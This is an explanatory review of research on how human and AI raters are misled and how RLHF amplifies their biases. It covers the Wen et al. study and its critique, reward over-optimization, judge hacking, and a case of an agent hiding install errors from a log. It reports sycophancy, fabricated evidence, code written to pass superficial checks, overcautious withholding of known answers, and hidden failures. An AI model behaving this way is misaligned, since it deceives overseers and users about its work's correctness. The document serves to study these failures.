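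Clinicians usually prefer the answer they think is more accurate. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons from at least 736 clinicians, and analysed 5,168 in which the clinician had also scored both answers on medical criteria. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the one they had scored as more harmful 4.0% of the time. In 39% of cases the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other, and in 46% it was no safer. The paper presents these larger figures as evidence that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But in nearly all of these cases the clinician had scored the two answers equally, and it is reasonable to choose the clearer of two equally accurate answers.

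Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.59 compared with 0.55). The paper calls the first group surface features, but completeness can be a matter of substance in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign may be dangerous. All the features together gave only 0.73, so the two groups overlap a great deal. The answers the clinicians chose were longer on average, which suggests that expertise doesn't remove the preference for length.

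The main gap in this evidence is that the same clinicians chose between the answers and scored their accuracy. An error that fooled a clinician would have made the answer more likely to be chosen and raised its accuracy score. The 2.1% figure therefore measures how often clinicians preferred an answer they thought was less accurate, and doesn't include errors they missed.

### Does more time help?

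It isn't surprising that the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed things, because they had little time. Those who looked for errors had to read two answers, check each for up to ten types of error, and look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. They received 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. Those who only scored quality received 30 pence a pair, or less than a minute and a half at the same hourly rate.

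A checklist of specific errors may help. Raters who looked for those errors first gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of raters who hadn't seen the list. However, the first group had marked the errors themselves, so a general dislike of an answer could have affected both their marks and their overall scores. None of these experiments varied the time raters had for the same task, so they can't show how much extra time would help.

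In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics graded answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over several months without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two analysts graded the answers independently before reading the academics' comments. The first round had ten questions about real events, scored on a long list of criteria. The second had seven everyday problems and a simpler form. The third had six questions designed to mislead, and the academics were asked only to report errors.

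The evaluators often treated a large number of references as a sign of credibility, even when the references were poor. They confused correctness with depth, and one complained that a complete answer was too brief. In the third round, one question was about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly pointed out that the charter doesn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported a problem. The evaluators made these mistakes even though they knew the purpose of the experiment and were familiar with the technology.

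These are useful examples, but the study is too small to show how common such mistakes are. All six participants, including the person who ran the sessions, belonged to the research team and came from one institution. The questions and the grading form both changed between rounds, so either could explain a difference in results. A copying mistake spoiled the citation ratings in the first round. Both evaluators and analysts said the work overwhelmed them, so spending more time on grading may tire raters as well as make them more careful, and the analysts may have made mistakes too.

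### Patterns of error

| Cue | Direction of error | Strength of evidence | Does more time or expertise reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | Raters report fewer factual errors | Moderate: one experiment, older models, few reference labels | Not directly tested |
| Expressed uncertainty | Often lowers ratings, but so do firm opinions on controversial subjects | Mixed and correlational | Unknown |
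| Refusal | Usually costs more than a factual error, even when refusing is right | Strong for ordinary users, though some datasets favour refusing harmful requests | Unclear |
| Length | Raises ratings and makes answers seem more informative | Strong for the preference, weak for how often it misleads | Mixed: no clear effect among scientists, but clinicians' preferred answers were longer |
| Lists and headings | Raise ratings | Strong but correlational | Unknown |
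| Number of citations | Irrelevant citations help almost as much as relevant ones | Moderate: one large set of users' votes | Expertise probably helps, though results conflict |
| Overall impression | A fault in one respect makes raters see faults in others | Moderate: a direct test and a small study of academics | Expertise doesn't remove it; a checklist may help |

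## How can a small bias in ratings become a large bias in the model?

Many of the biases in human ratings are modest. In the audit by Movva and colleagues, for example, heavily formatted answers won only about 60% of comparisons on LMArena. But if a developer optimizes a model hard enough on such votes, the model can end up giving the kind of answer raters slightly prefer almost every time, rather than in proportion to the votes.

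Shapira and colleagues worked out when a small bias in ratings becomes a large bias in the model. Their paper is about sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence), but its main theorem applies to any trait of an answer, including being convincing and wrong.

### Reweighting the starting answers

For any one question, the trade-off between reward and drift that β controls has a simple solution:

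new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This training only makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones less common, so an answer that the starting model would never give still has a probability of zero afterwards. Real training only approximates the solution, because the developer may stop early and the model can't adjust every answer separately.

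In the planet example, the starting model outputs Venus 30% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer that answer, so its reward is ln 1.5 higher than Mercury's. Each unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of Venus by 1.5. At β = 5, the odds rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 3.25, or a probability of 76%. The last column of the table shows the result if 60% of raters prefer Mercury instead.

| β | Venus share if 60% of raters prefer Venus | Venus share if 60% of raters prefer Mercury |
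|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

Venus becomes the model's usual answer once β passes about 2.1. But the same process favors the correct answer when the reward gap is reversed. If 60% of raters prefer Mercury, 40% of them are wrong, yet at β = 5 the model is wrong only 5% of the time. Fallible raters can therefore produce a model that is right much more often than they are, provided that most of them prefer the correct answer.

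In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case, which they call preference collapse. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and there is no penalty for drift, the highest-scoring model gives that answer every time. At β = 1, a model that starts evenly split between two answers ends up matching the raters' proportions. The model in the planet example reaches only 39% at β = 1 because it started with a leaning towards Mercury. Xiao and colleagues ran experiments with penalties equivalent to β = 1, 2 and 10, so the larger values in the table are within the range that researchers try.

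They also propose a different penalty, designed to make the model match the raters' proportions whatever its starting point. Matching the raters makes sense for a question of taste, such as whether to suggest tea or coffee. On the planet question, a model that matched them would still be wrong 60% of the time.

### When a trait becomes more common

Theorem 1 in the paper by Shapira and colleagues gives the exact change in any trait:

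average after training − average before = Cov(trait, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The trait can be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, here across the starting model's answers. Since Z is always positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it tend to get more weight. For the planet question at β = 1, setting Mercury's reward to zero gives weights of 1 for Mercury and 1.5 for Venus. The covariance is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, and Z is 1.15. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.091, which is Venus's rise from 30% to 39%.

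Under weak pressure the condition is simpler, because e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward when β is small. If p is the share of starting answers with the trait, then

change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

where the reward gap is the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of the others. To find the direction of the change, you only need to know which average is higher. The approximation works fairly well even at β = 1, where it predicts a rise of 8.5 percentage points for Venus instead of 9.1. Theorem 2 extends this to a whole set of questions. If the trait and the reward have a positive covariance on average, any sufficiently weak pressure makes the trait more common.

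The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is almost nothing to amplify in such a model. This protection weakens as β rises. If the starting model answered Venus only 1% of the time, the share of Venus answers would rise to 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. By Theorem 3,

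change = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Selection multiplies each answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. A trait can therefore spread if it is common among the very best-scoring answers, even if most answers with that trait score poorly. This formula is exact as long as no two answers tie.

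### From votes to the reward gap

Optimization amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create it. Under Theorem 4, the gap comes from the raters' preferences, assuming that the developer has enough votes to know those preferences exactly and that the Bradley–Terry formula fits them. The gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the false answer, taken over every pair of one false and one true answer. How raters choose between two false answers, or between two true ones, doesn't affect the gap.

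A perfectly trained reward model keeps any preference that raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an example from Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters favour typical text even when the responses are equally correct. Typical text is text to which a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigns a high probability.

Because the theorem averages log-odds, a false answer can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten Venus answers are polished and beat Mercury 60% of the time, while the rest are garbled and win only 1% of the time. Venus wins 54% of comparisons overall. But a 1% chance of winning has log-odds of −4.6, which lowers the average to about −0.09, so Mercury has the higher average reward.

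This helps Mercury only when optimization is very weak. Optimization quickly makes the garbled answers rare, and the polished ones then have more influence. Once β passes about 0.1, Venus is more common than it was at the start, and by β = 5 its share is about 75%.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few high-reward true answers reverse the bias toward false ones. Every false answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of true answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 3. False answers have a much higher average reward, so weak optimization pressure makes them more common. But when the pressure, β, exceeds about 2.2, the true answers with a reward of 3 outweigh them, and the share of false answers falls below where it started.

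*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a worse one 2% of the time. The reward depends partly on how acceptable an answer is and partly on an irrelevant feature, and because of that feature the worst answer scores highest. Since that answer is so rare, reward and acceptability are still correlated across the starting model's output, and a developer who checked a sample would probably think the reward model was sound. Strong optimization for this reward would then favour the worst answer.

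Real raters may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula at all. They might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Theorem 5 allows for this by subtracting a margin:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often one side wins, and all true and predicted win rates must lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is two percentage points, the margin is 0.22, so Venus's lead of 0.41 would still leave a positive gap. If the error is four points, the margin is 0.44, and the theorem no longer guarantees the direction.

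### What real reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour false answers in practice, using factual questions to which the user adds a mistaken guess. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other versions, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

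For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting answers. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models.

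The 30 to 40% figure has some weaknesses. The researchers produced the two sets of answers with different hidden instructions and didn't control for length or how encouraging the answers sounded, so the figure may partly reflect a preference for a warmer style. It also measures how often the agreeing answer was preferred, not by how much. And since the prompts were designed to contain a user's mistake, the figure for ordinary questions could be quite different. A few prompts have no true answer, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

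The researchers then tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N increased, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. The design partly guarantees this result, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select the answers. But they had measured the gap on answers that other models were instructed to write, and it could have failed to carry over to answers that a new model gave without those instructions.

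They also compared that model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic on the full set of prompts. The reward was higher for correction than for agreement on most of those prompts, so counting them wouldn't have predicted this result. The difference in reward may have been larger on the prompts where agreement scored higher, or the reward model used in training may have had different preferences from the ones they tested.

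A mixture of gaps like this could also hide the effect from anyone who looks only at overall accuracy. Suppose there are 100 questions like the planet question, each with a 30% chance of a false answer at the start. On 35 of them, 60% of raters prefer the false answer, and on the other 65, 60% prefer the true one. At β = 5, the model's overall error rate is still 30%, but it is now wrong 5% of the time on the 65 questions and 76% of the time on the 35, where people are less likely to notice its errors.

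Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would stop agreement from growing, and conjecture that the bias is worse when users rate answers to their own prompts, but they test neither idea.

### Over-optimization

Optimizing a model too heavily against a learned reward can make it worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, varying how strongly they optimized for the reward, and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

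Length was part of the problem. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Measuring this properly takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and training smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized against a smaller model, its own score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

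gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets, and the fall is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher peak. The penalty for drift didn't improve the best achievable result and acted much like stopping early.

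These curves measure how far the learned reward departs from the ratings, not how far the ratings depart from the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the second problem, because it counted whatever the gold model preferred as correct. When the learned reward departs from the ratings, the result can be obvious. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The model trained on it apologized so persistently that training collapsed. But as a model's answers shift from Mercury to Venus, its ratings from these raters improve, so a developer who stopped training when the ratings peaked would stop too late.

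Over-optimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found nearly the same curve for direct preference optimization and related methods. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. Developers can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model as they go. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. New ratings don't help with a shared misconception, because the new raters would prefer Venus too.

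The newest result concerns how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling on the improvement in true reward for a simplified model of the problem:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the amount of drift the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much the true reward varies between answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on what the data can support by less than 40%. In experiments with a gold model over that range, the best achievable reward followed the predicted curve closely, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels.

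Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M, so that a developer with more comparisons optimizes harder. This makes sense if the raters' errors are random, as they were in the experiment. But if the raters share a misconception, following this advice would push the model further towards the wrong answer, Venus.

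## Has this training been shown to make wrong answers more convincing?

Only tests on people can show whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing, because formulas and reward models can show only that optimization favours some wrong answers. Wen and colleagues ran such a test and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Raters spent 150 hours judging answers a model gave before and after it was trained on a reward meant to imitate human ratings, and the researchers compared the raters' verdicts with the known correct answers. The study provides the most direct evidence for the claim, but three other researchers have since examined its code and cast doubt on much of that evidence.

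### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 4,000 words. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of coding challenges.

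The models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples and then trained them by reinforcement learning. For reading, they used two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the "general" one was trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, an earlier name for LMArena. For programming, they used the stand-in described earlier, which rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests, so no human ratings entered the training directly.

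Thirty-five people judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs. The researchers had recruited 45 readers and 20 programmers, but after a trial round they dismissed those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the whole passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. None of the judges knew which model had written an answer or saw the same question twice.

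These conditions were better than those of ordinary rating work in one respect, because the raters had to say whether an answer was correct, not whether they liked it, and they earned more for being right. On the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and any other verdict paid $1.50. On the programming task, a fully confident verdict paid $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

### More approval, no more accuracy

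Raters approved more answers after training in all three setups, while correctness barely changed.

| Setup | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

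The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fair but leaves roughly 100 of the 250 questions in each setup. "Unsure" counted as rejecting the answer, so a rater who couldn't decide about a correct answer was scored as wrong. The 58.5% error rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raters judged answers worse than they would have by guessing.

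One possible explanation is that the raters simply became more trusting, perhaps because the trained model wrote better prose. They would then have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The figures in the table let us check this. Approving one more wrong answer raises both approval and error, while approving one more right answer raises approval and lowers error. If correctness stayed exactly the same, then

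extra approvals of wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error) / 2

For programming this gives 14.4 points, the entire rise in approval, so right programs gained nothing. With the general reward, wrong answers gained 8.4 points and right ones 1.0. With the task-specific reward, wrong answers gained 10.8 and right ones lost 4.8. The raters got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (in signal detection terms, their sensitivity fell). Greater willingness to approve answers wouldn't produce this pattern alone.

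The raters seem to have tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's answers. Readers used the full three minutes with both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading setups and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The p-values were 0.003 for each reading setup and 0.049 for programming, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. These tests compare raters, so they can't show whether a second training run would have produced the same kind of model.

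### What changed in the answers

Both the starting model and the trained model produced invented evidence on the reading task, but the trained model's was more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds towards free-to-read journals, the starting model's argument for the wrong option relied on loose general reasoning. The trained model's argument for the same option used long quotations full of figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues class these statistics as fabricated, but a rater wrote that the statistics indicated the answer was correct.

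Some of the evidence was real but selective. A question about a science fiction story asked what the Belphins were, and both versions of the model wrongly answered that they were an alien race rather than robots. Raters noticed that the starting model's quotation didn't support this, but they thought the trained model had supplied the evidence needed, even though they could check it against the story. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave raters an easy reason to reject its answer.

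Training changed the wrong programs in ways that made their errors harder for raters to catch. Before training, the wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried, even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting model's program passed 58.3%. After training, the wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing and less on reading. They also had fewer of the lines that programmers look for first, such as one that could read past the end of a list.

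Selection can explain why the programs passed the raters' tests, since training rewarded passing the same kind of easy tests. The loss of readability is harder to explain, because the reward didn't depend on it. Perhaps writing code around special cases is an easy way to pass a few simple tests without solving the general problem.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the true reward instead, and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original reward. So reinforcement learning by itself doesn't make errors this convincing, and the choice of reward matters. On the reading task, though, the control rewarded only the choice of option and ignored the argument. The arguments came out unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". The control therefore doesn't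 show what would happen under a reward that reliably scored good arguments above bad ones.

### Did anyone intend it?

Wen and colleagues also claimed that the misleading behaviour they found was unintended, which is why so many people cited the paper. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, by prompting a model to deceive people, training one to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, or designing rewards that invited manipulation. Wen and colleagues call the result of such methods "I-Sophistry", for "intended", and the unintended kind "U-Sophistry". To count as U-Sophistry, a behaviour has to mislead people and arise from an innocuous reward, innocuous training data and an innocuous prompt. A boat in a video game that circles endlessly to collect points has innocuous origins, but it doesn't count because anyone watching can see that it isn't racing.

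If a model deceives because a researcher told it to, we learn only that it can, but if it does so after ordinary training, we should expect the same in ordinary products. The two cases may also need different defences. A probe of internal activations was nearly perfect at catching a deliberately sabotaged model but did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues trained. They wrote that their effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and critics have mainly disputed this claim.

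### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on the experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the reading task with the original code and the general reward, the learned reward rose and accuracy drifted down, as in the original experiment. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that always picks the same letter will be right on about half of the questions, whatever the story says.

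Chandna and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. During training, the program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged the information insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. When it answered from the full stories, it was right 95% and 92% of the time, respectively, so its judgements are probably fairly reliable.

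The reward model had even less information, because it saw only the question, the two options and the argument, and none of the story. It could tell a real quotation from an invented one, or a right answer from a wrong one, only by how the argument sounded. The paper's main text doesn't mention this or the shortened stories. A table in the appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but a reader would have to be looking for the omission to notice it. Chandna and colleagues are therefore slightly unfair when they complain that the paper never mentions it.

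The trained model and its reward model saw only shortened stories, while the raters then saw the complete ones. A model with only a shortened story can do little to become more accurate, but it can still get a higher reward by arguing better. In the control, rewarding correct answers did raise correctness, so if that run used the same shortened stories, they must have contained some usable information, though there can't have been much of it.

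The code also cut short roughly 30 to 35% of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit could have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, and they didn't rerun that task.

### Running it again with the story

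Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't handle texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. They also wrote new prompts and asked the model to reason before answering instead of answering first. This time the learned reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy ended at 70% or slightly above.

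In one passage of the critique, accuracy rises from 36% to 70%, and in another from 49% to 72%. On a question with two options, 36% is well below chance. That figure may count unfinished responses as wrong, since early in training the model often ran out of space before it reached an answer. Part of the rise from 36% would then come from learning the format. A rise from 49% to 72% would still be large, whereas accuracy stayed flat in the original.

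So many changes at once make it hard to know what helped. For example, the new prompts describe a system that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, which would be a direct defence against invented evidence. Chandna and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, which removes part of an experiment to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy dropped back to about chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. Unlike in the original setup, though, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

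This result suggests that the decline in the original depended on the older model or its prompts, which makes the finding look fragile. The critics didn't have the computing budget to separate these two effects. The result also contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking (a rise in learned reward without the intended improvement) "entirely" to the missing information. In the ablation, the information was still missing, but there was no reward hacking as the critics define it.

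More importantly, Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They argue that a model has to fool the reward model before it can learn to fool people, so a model that doesn't fool the reward model is unlikely to fool people. That is reasonable for accuracy, but Wen and colleagues' central finding was about how people respond to the answers that are still wrong, which make up 28% of the total for a model with 72% accuracy. Nobody has measured whether people accept those errors more readily than the starting model's.

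Both things could be true at once. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Before training, 24% of all answers would be wrong and accepted. After training, 20% would be. Someone using the model would be misled a little less often overall, but would be much worse at noticing when it happened. (This combines numbers from two different models, so it is only an illustration.)

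### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues responded in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They describe the study as a model organism, a system that researchers build to have a certain problem so that they can examine it, and they consider the flaws in the reward to be the subject of the study. They did not prompt the model to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or reward deception as such. They think the reward model's flaws differ enough from those of real raters that the effect on people still counts as unintended.

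They also defend the setup as realistic. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, and because earlier experiments on supervising models had also withheld the text from the judges. On the shortened stories, they point out that popular training software often truncates its inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem. They accept that intention is a matter of degree.

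The argument about limited time is better than the one about truncation, because raters do skip the reading. But in the earlier experiments the judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second model arguing the opposite side, and Wen and colleagues' reward model had neither. Truncation may be common, but a developer who noticed that seven in eight training questions couldn't be answered from the text supplied would fix it. The description of the study as a model organism is also hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Wen and colleagues contrast their methods with those of researchers who used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked".

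The label "unintended" is still accurate in the sense that nobody asked for the deception, and nobody disputes that Wen and colleagues meant the model to answer correctly. But the label also implied that a competent developer following normal practice would get the same result, and the reading experiments are now poor evidence for that.

### What is left of the result

The human data remain valid despite any problem in the training code, which affects how the model came to write as it did, not how people responded to it. People who could read the whole story and earned more for being right accepted a false argument 65 to 70% of the time after the model was trained, up from 41 to 47% before. So training a model to maximize a reward computed without the evidence can make its errors more convincing even to people who have the evidence. This had been in doubt because the model might have learned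 tricks that worked only on the reward model.

The programming result holds up better than the reading results because its reward was connected to correctness. Correct programs pass easy tests, so the model could have earned its reward by writing them. But the reward came from an automatic check, so the result supports only the claim that rewarding work for passing a superficial check produces work that passes superficial checks, including new ones that people devise. The only evidence about training on people's actual votes comes from the two reading setups, both of which have the missing-story problem.

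How far this applies to real rating work depends on how much raters check. In the reading experiments the training reward did no checking at all, and zero may be a special case. Suppose an answer with an invented quotation beats an honest one 60% of the time when the rater doesn't check, but only 5% of the time when the rater does. If raters check a share q of the comparisons, the invented quotation wins

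0.60 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q

of them, which falls below one half once q is above about 18%. With these made-up figures, raters who looked up fewer than one quotation in five would be enough to turn the reward against invention. There is a catch, however. The reward model has to apply the lesson to new answers, and it can only tell invented quotations from real ones if it sees the source too. Otherwise it may learn to distrust quotations in general.

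So the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when a developer asks raters about a short document and shows the reward model the same document. It is more relevant when neither the raters nor the reward model will look at the facts behind an answer, as when the answer summarizes hundreds of pages or reports on hours of work by an AI agent. Even then, the size of the effect is uncertain. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

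### Later experiments

No published study seems to have repeated the human evaluation with the story restored. The closest is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared the decisions people made with help from an AI assistant before and after the assistant was trained with RLHF. Most of the newer work replaces the human raters with AI judges, which are cheap enough to allow many training runs. These experiments can test whether wrong answers become more convincing to a judge that has the whole question, but they can't show that people would be fooled.

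It appears that this training can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model judging from the problem and solution whether each final answer was right. Accuracy on new problems first rose to a peak of 72.6%, above the 66.7% the judge achieved when it solved the problems itself. Accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less informative. Training with the known answers as the reward reached 77.3%.

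In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three AI judges supplied the reward, and an answer had to satisfy all of them. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy didn't change. A fourth judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. Wen and colleagues found a similar transfer from the reward to people, but here it reached another AI judge and occurred without any truncated text. In a check of 128 problems, a judge that had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's accepted only about 1% of the wrong ones. So the judge could solve the problems, but went wrong when it started from an answer it had been given.

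*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) adds a control like Wen and colleagues'. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy stayed flat when an AI judge supplied the reward and rose by 5.4 percentage points when the reward was based on the correct answers. For a smaller model, neither reward produced a clear gain, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge. In 33 of 42 runs, judge hacking began before accuracy peaked. A model can therefore get better at the task and at passing off its mistakes as correct at the same time, the possibility left open by the rerun of the reading experiment.

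The errors in these studies can be obvious. A judge accepted one solution in which the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A person would probably catch that, so the percentages shouldn't be read as predictions about human raters.

Making the judge stricter can reduce wrong answers, but it also leads models to withhold right ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models on factual questions using judges that had no reference answers. Tightening one judge's threshold cut the trained model's wrong answers from 31% to 2%, but the model then refused many questions it could have answered. Across the judges, the strict setting led models to withhold between 20 and 44 known answers per 100 new questions. The judges tended to reject the same right answers, so adding more judges wouldn't have recovered most of them.

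## What happens when the rater cannot see the relevant facts?

A rater who isn't sure which planet is closest could look it up. But some answers depend on facts that only the model had access to, such as the error message from a command it ran. The rater then has to judge the work from the model's account of it, and extra time or expertise may not help.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in this situation. In their theory the rater sees part of what happened and infers the rest. If several explanations fit what is on the screen, the rater values the work at their average:

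apparent reward = sum of (belief in each explanation × its true reward)

This rater is better than a real one in most ways. It knows exactly what each outcome is worth, isn't swayed by confidence or length, and compares two pieces of work using the Bradley–Terry formula. Its only handicap is that it doesn't see everything, but as a result, training maximizes the apparent reward, which can differ from the true one.

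### A failure that leaves no trace

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. If the agent installs CUDA normally, any error appears in the log, but the agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If it does and CUDA fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

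Suppose the installation works half of the time, and a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early or hid a failure. With rewards from the paper, the outcomes are:

| What happened | What the log shows | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error reported | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
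| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 | −2 |

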